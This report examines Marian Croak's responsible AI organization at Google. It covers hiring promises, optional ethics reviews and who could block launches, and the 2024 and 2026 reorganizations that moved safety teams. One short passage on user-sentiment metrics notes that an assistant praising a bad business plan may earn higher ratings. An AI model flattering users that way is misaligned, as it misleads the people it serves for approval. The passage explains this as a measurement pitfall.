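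Croak, Pichai, Dean and two other executives signed a company statement that also places safety above business considerations. *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* adds that Google wants its work on responsible AI to "help shape" innovation but not slow it down. These aims can conflict when safety work causes delay, as in 2022, when Google withheld its image generator Imagen from the public after it favored lighter skin and Western gender stereotypes in small internal tests. That decision supports Croak's account of the company's priorities better than her argument that ethics and commercial success go together, since Google gave up an early launch.

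By August 2026, when TIME named her among the 100 most influential people in AI, Croak was talking more about what AI does for its users. Developers usually compare models by technical test scores and by how quickly they start answering. Croak told Stokel-Walker (2026), in TIME's *Marian Croak*, that she would "love to see the human dimension" in those comparisons. She wants the industry to judge models by user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value. The profile reports that research on such measures already feeds into Google's models, but names no study or result. It also discloses that TIME has a technology partnership with Google.

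User sentiment is the easiest of these to measure, because a company can ask people whether an answer helped. But people often like being agreed with, so an assistant that praises a bad business plan may get a higher rating that day than one that points out the flaw.

Croak's organization had already done some of the groundwork for cultural intelligence. Meier-Hellstern's group studied how people from different backgrounds disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and published a dataset that preserves those disagreements, which averages can conceal. Suppose 80 of 100 raters come from one culture and 20 from another, and that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second find a reply acceptable. Overall, 78% approve, even though most of the smaller group object. A developer who reported results for each group would see the problem, but would still have to decide how much disagreement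 to accept.

To measure lasting value, researchers could give an assistant to some people chosen at random, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' work months later. They could also test what people can still do without the assistant, which bears on another of Croak's aims. She told TIME that AI should "not default to automation" and should work with people in a way that preserves human judgment. In 2022, she had similarly said that users should collaborate with AI systems instead of letting them take full control. An assistant that involves the user may save less time at first than one that finishes a task alone, but it may leave the user better able to notice its mistakes.

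## How much staff and authority did the organization have, and what has become of it?

On May 11, 2021, less than three months into the job, Croak said at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double her team to 200 researchers. She also said Pichai had promised a bigger operating budget for evaluating code and products, according to Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a reprint of the Journal's report. The hiring was to happen "in the coming years", but Croak gave no specific timetable, and Google told Tech Brew it had no more details to share on funding.

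It was a bad time to recruit. Candidates had turned down interviews, and a leading AI ethics conference had suspended Google's sponsorship. The day before Croak spoke, three groups that support underrepresented AI researchers, including Black in AI and Queer in AI, had ended their sponsorship ties with Google. Meredith Whittaker, a cofounder of the AI Now Institute, said Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". She expected the company to hire people who would accept the title of ethics researcher and not ask awkward questions. Croak called the departures a tragedy and said she took the job because she thought she could provide some stability.

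### Counting the staff

Doubling to 200 implies that Croak started with about 100 researchers. In March 2022, Jana wrote that Croak's and Gennai's teams together had more than 200 people, but this doesn't show that Croak's had doubled, because the total included Gennai's social scientists, policy advisors and legal experts. If Gennai's team had 50 people, Croak's had grown to roughly 150, and if it had 100, Croak's had barely grown.

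Later that year, Google said in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* that more than 200 employees worked full time on putting responsible AI into practice. That count covered all of Google, so it presumably included Gennai's reviewers and specialists in the product divisions. If it also included Croak's researchers, her organization may well have had fewer than 200 people. But Google may have left out staff who only did research, and "more than 200" sets no upper limit. A spokesman had told Bloomberg in spring 2021 that "hundreds of people" at Google worked on responsible AI, which is too vague to compare with either figure.

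In June 2022, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* reported that Google had declined to give a timetable or any numbers on hiring and funding. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" and that the plan had seemed more like marketing than reality. She had left Google in February with Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, to join the research institute that Gebru founded. Croak replied that Google was "continuing to grow our teams" and increasing its overall investment.

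Both accounts could be right, since a team can grow without doubling and the promise was for several years. But Croak's reply contained no figures. Google had announced a target but withheld the actual number when a journalist asked, which makes Hanna's account more believable. Her direct knowledge ended in February 2022, though, and the organization may have reached 200 later.

### Who could stop a launch

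The product divisions, such as Search, Ads and YouTube, decided what to launch, not Croak's researchers or Gennai's reviewers. A larger staff would have little effect if product teams could ignore its findings.

A team building a new model could use tools from Croak's organization, consult experts during office hours, or ask for ProFair testing, in which Gennai's staff deliberately looked for unfair results. Before launch, the team could request a review against the AI Principles. Reviewers considered how severe, likely and frequent a possible harm would be, as well as the harm of not launching. Suppose a medical tool would wrongly reassure 2 patients in every 1,000 but find a disease in 10 others whose doctors would have missed it. Blocking the tool would leave those 10 undiagnosed, so a reviewer might look for a way to fix the errors and still launch.

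Reviewers could approve a project, attach conditions or refuse approval. The Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision on applications that might affect several product areas. Google wrote in its 2022 progress update that reviewers usually approved a launch provided that the team followed their suggestions. The update describes their findings as "launch guidance", so it is unclear whether a product division could overrule a refusal.

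A division could also avoid a review by not requesting one. In Google's description of the process, teams "request" a review, and most teams were not required to seek the reviewers' guidance, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in Croak's organization, told Tech Brew that other divisions were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from it. He and his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would make the product better, and if they failed, the team carried on without them. He said YouTube and SafeSearch, which hear from customers when something goes wrong, did seek out reviews, but he considered them exceptions. Lemoine became widely known that month for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, but his account of the reviews does not depend on that claim, and it fits Google's own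 description. He also thought the company's efforts were "heading in the right direction".

Persuasion sometimes worked. At the Journal event, Croak described software that detected abnormal heart rhythms from a fingertip placed on an Android phone. Her team helped find that it made more errors for people with darker skin, and the developers had to deal with the problem before release. The company also had a commercial reason to fix it, since a heart monitor that fails for many customers is a bad product. An optional review is much weaker when the safer choice would cost the company money, because the team with the most to lose can decide not to request one.

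Reviewers' warnings delayed and shaped Google's release of image generators that could depict people, but did not stop it permanently. After reviewers warned of faked photographs and harmful stereotypes, the company blocked its models from producing pictures of people, even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because competitors' models could produce them. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could pick out the realistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow pictures of people without photorealistic faces. In 2023 it discussed realistic faces again, weighing the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters.

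Croak may have had more authority than her organization did. She sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council in 2020. It is unclear whether she kept her seat, but if she did, she had a say in the council's final decisions, including those on LaMDA.

### Coordination, publication and power

Doshi, the head of product, argued that bringing the teams under one leadership had made them more effective. She said they had clearer goals, talked to each other more and were more visible to senior management. One of her examples was turning earlier research on model cards and data cards into infrastructure that could produce these documents more automatically.

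Hanna said that the scope of responsible AI at Google had not expanded. Baker said that product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons, and that there was a push to keep the research separate from products. These complaints do not contradict Doshi, who was mostly describing how the responsible AI teams worked with each other. Better coordination could still give those teams some influence over products. A busy product team is more likely to document its data if software automates most of the process.

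Coordination did little to help researchers publish. Hanna recalled that Croak told the team to continue its research, but that the approval process remained "really arduous". Hanna called the process arbitrary because a paper's approval could depend on who reviewed it. Google had promised clearer rules in February 2021, but sixteen months later it would not say whether it had changed the process.

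In its 2022 update, Google wrote that its researchers could "confidently pursue and then publish" work on responsible AI. It had also compiled a public collection of more than 200 papers on the subject. That output is substantial, but the number of published papers doesn't show what authors may have cut to win approval or decided not to submit. Hanna's account doesn't make clear whether Croak tried and failed to change the rules or did not try.

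Baker thought neither staff nor money would solve the underlying problem. In 2021, while still at Google, Baker had called the hiring plan "nothing but posturing" as long as executives could block or fire researchers they found threatening. A year later Baker said that if management "wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could". The same would be true of internal critics at almost any company, whoever led them, so Croak could not have fixed the problem by running her organization well. Whittaker suggested working outside the management structure, through support for whistleblowers and organizing by researchers together with the communities most at risk from AI.

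### The breakup of the Responsible Innovation team

Gennai's team was the first to leave, in 2022, when Google moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity and called the move a sign of maturity. The next year, amid a rush of generative AI products, the number of reviews more than doubled to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). The company also said it reviewed all generative AI projects. If so, reviews had become routine for the most important new products, even though most teams still did not have to seek the reviewers' guidance.

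Google also wrote that it was folding these reviews into its general system for managing business risks and spreading the work across different departments. According to Digital Watch, press reports in January 2024 revealed that Gennai had left suddenly and that 90% of the team had moved to Trust and Safety, part of the global affairs division. Google Research's staff page for Reena Jana, the Responsible Innovation employee who interviewed Croak and Gennai in 2022, now lists her in Trust and Safety as well.

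The breakup made some employees doubt that Google could keep its commitments. Google said the work would continue and that the change put the team at the center of its trust and safety efforts, but it gave few details of how reviews would work. A check built into every launch could be harder to avoid than a review that teams have to request. But Google no longer had a separate team whose main job was to check projects against the Principles. Croak's organization had also lost its closest partner, and Gennai had said in 2022 that neither group could work without the other.

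### The move to Google DeepMind

Three months later, in April 2024, Google reorganized Croak's side of the work. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, the division formed in 2023 that builds the company's main AI models. He wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google was also moving the rest of its model building there.

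The move partly addressed Lemoine and Baker's complaints. Researchers who work beside a model's developers can find a problem during training, when it may be easier to fix than after several products use the model. But Pichai did not announce any new power to delay a release.

Pichai did not mention Croak or list the teams that would move. At least two senior members of the organization, Meier-Hellstern and Doshi, ended up at DeepMind. After five years in the responsible AI job, Doshi now leads product strategy for the Gemini model, according to Google (2025). Gemini is Google's main model, so the company at least gave this work to someone who knows its risks. Google Research's website still described Croak's organization in August 2026, either because part of it had not moved or because the page was out of date.

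### Changes in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Jeff Dean was leaving Google after 27 years. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, were starting an independent public benefit corporation, with Google as a founding investor. Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer.

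Croak reported to Dean in 2021 but probably no longer did by the time he left. Dean was then chief scientist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), and other executives had been running Google Research since at least April 2024. Dean had defended the decision on Gebru's paper and then overseen Croak's appointment, but his departure alone does not show that her job changed.

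Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes the Journal's report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September.

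Some members feared losing access to the work of Gemini's developers and no longer knowing enough to ask the right questions. They also worried about their independence. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. It denied that the change would affect its safety programs and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

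Google's reply does not address the worry about access. Being closer to other responsibility teams does not replace being close to the people who build the model, and Pichai gave that closeness as his reason for the 2024 move. The worry about independence is also reasonable, because a team that finds a dangerous flaw in Gemini would belong to the division that argues Google's case to governments. However, both worries were about a move that had not yet happened, and they are not evidence that anyone had suppressed a finding.

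It is not known whether this team came from Croak's organization. Some of its members may have, since Google moved the responsible AI teams from Research to DeepMind in 2024, and research on how people respond to chatbots resembles work that Croak's groups did. But none of the nine groups that her organization introduced in 2023 and 2024 specialized in testing for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and the summary of the Journal's report does not mention Croak. Comparing the figure of 90 with the promised 200 therefore does not show that her staff shrank.

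### Croak's present job

In August 2026, TIME called Croak vice president of Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology and said she led that work at Google. An undated NCWIT profile calls her vice president of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML (machine learning). The profile mentions her 2026 awards, so it was written or updated that year.

TIME gives Croak the same title as Google's page *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, but that page may be out of date. The latest honors it lists are from 2022, and the article it features is from January 2023. TIME interviewed Croak, which makes the title it gives her more credible, but it could still have taken the title from an outdated biography.

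The title NCWIT gives Croak fits the 2024 reorganization better. When Pichai moved the responsible AI teams to DeepMind, he kept "foundational ML and algorithms" as one of Google Research's three main areas. Croak may have stayed in Research, given up some of her responsible AI teams and taken on more general machine learning work. That would explain the new title, but neither Pichai's memo nor the NCWIT profile confirms it.

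Croak was still a vice president at Google in August 2026, working on human-centered AI. It is unclear which title is current, whether she belongs to Research or DeepMind, how many people work for her, and whether she or any of them can stop a product from launching.
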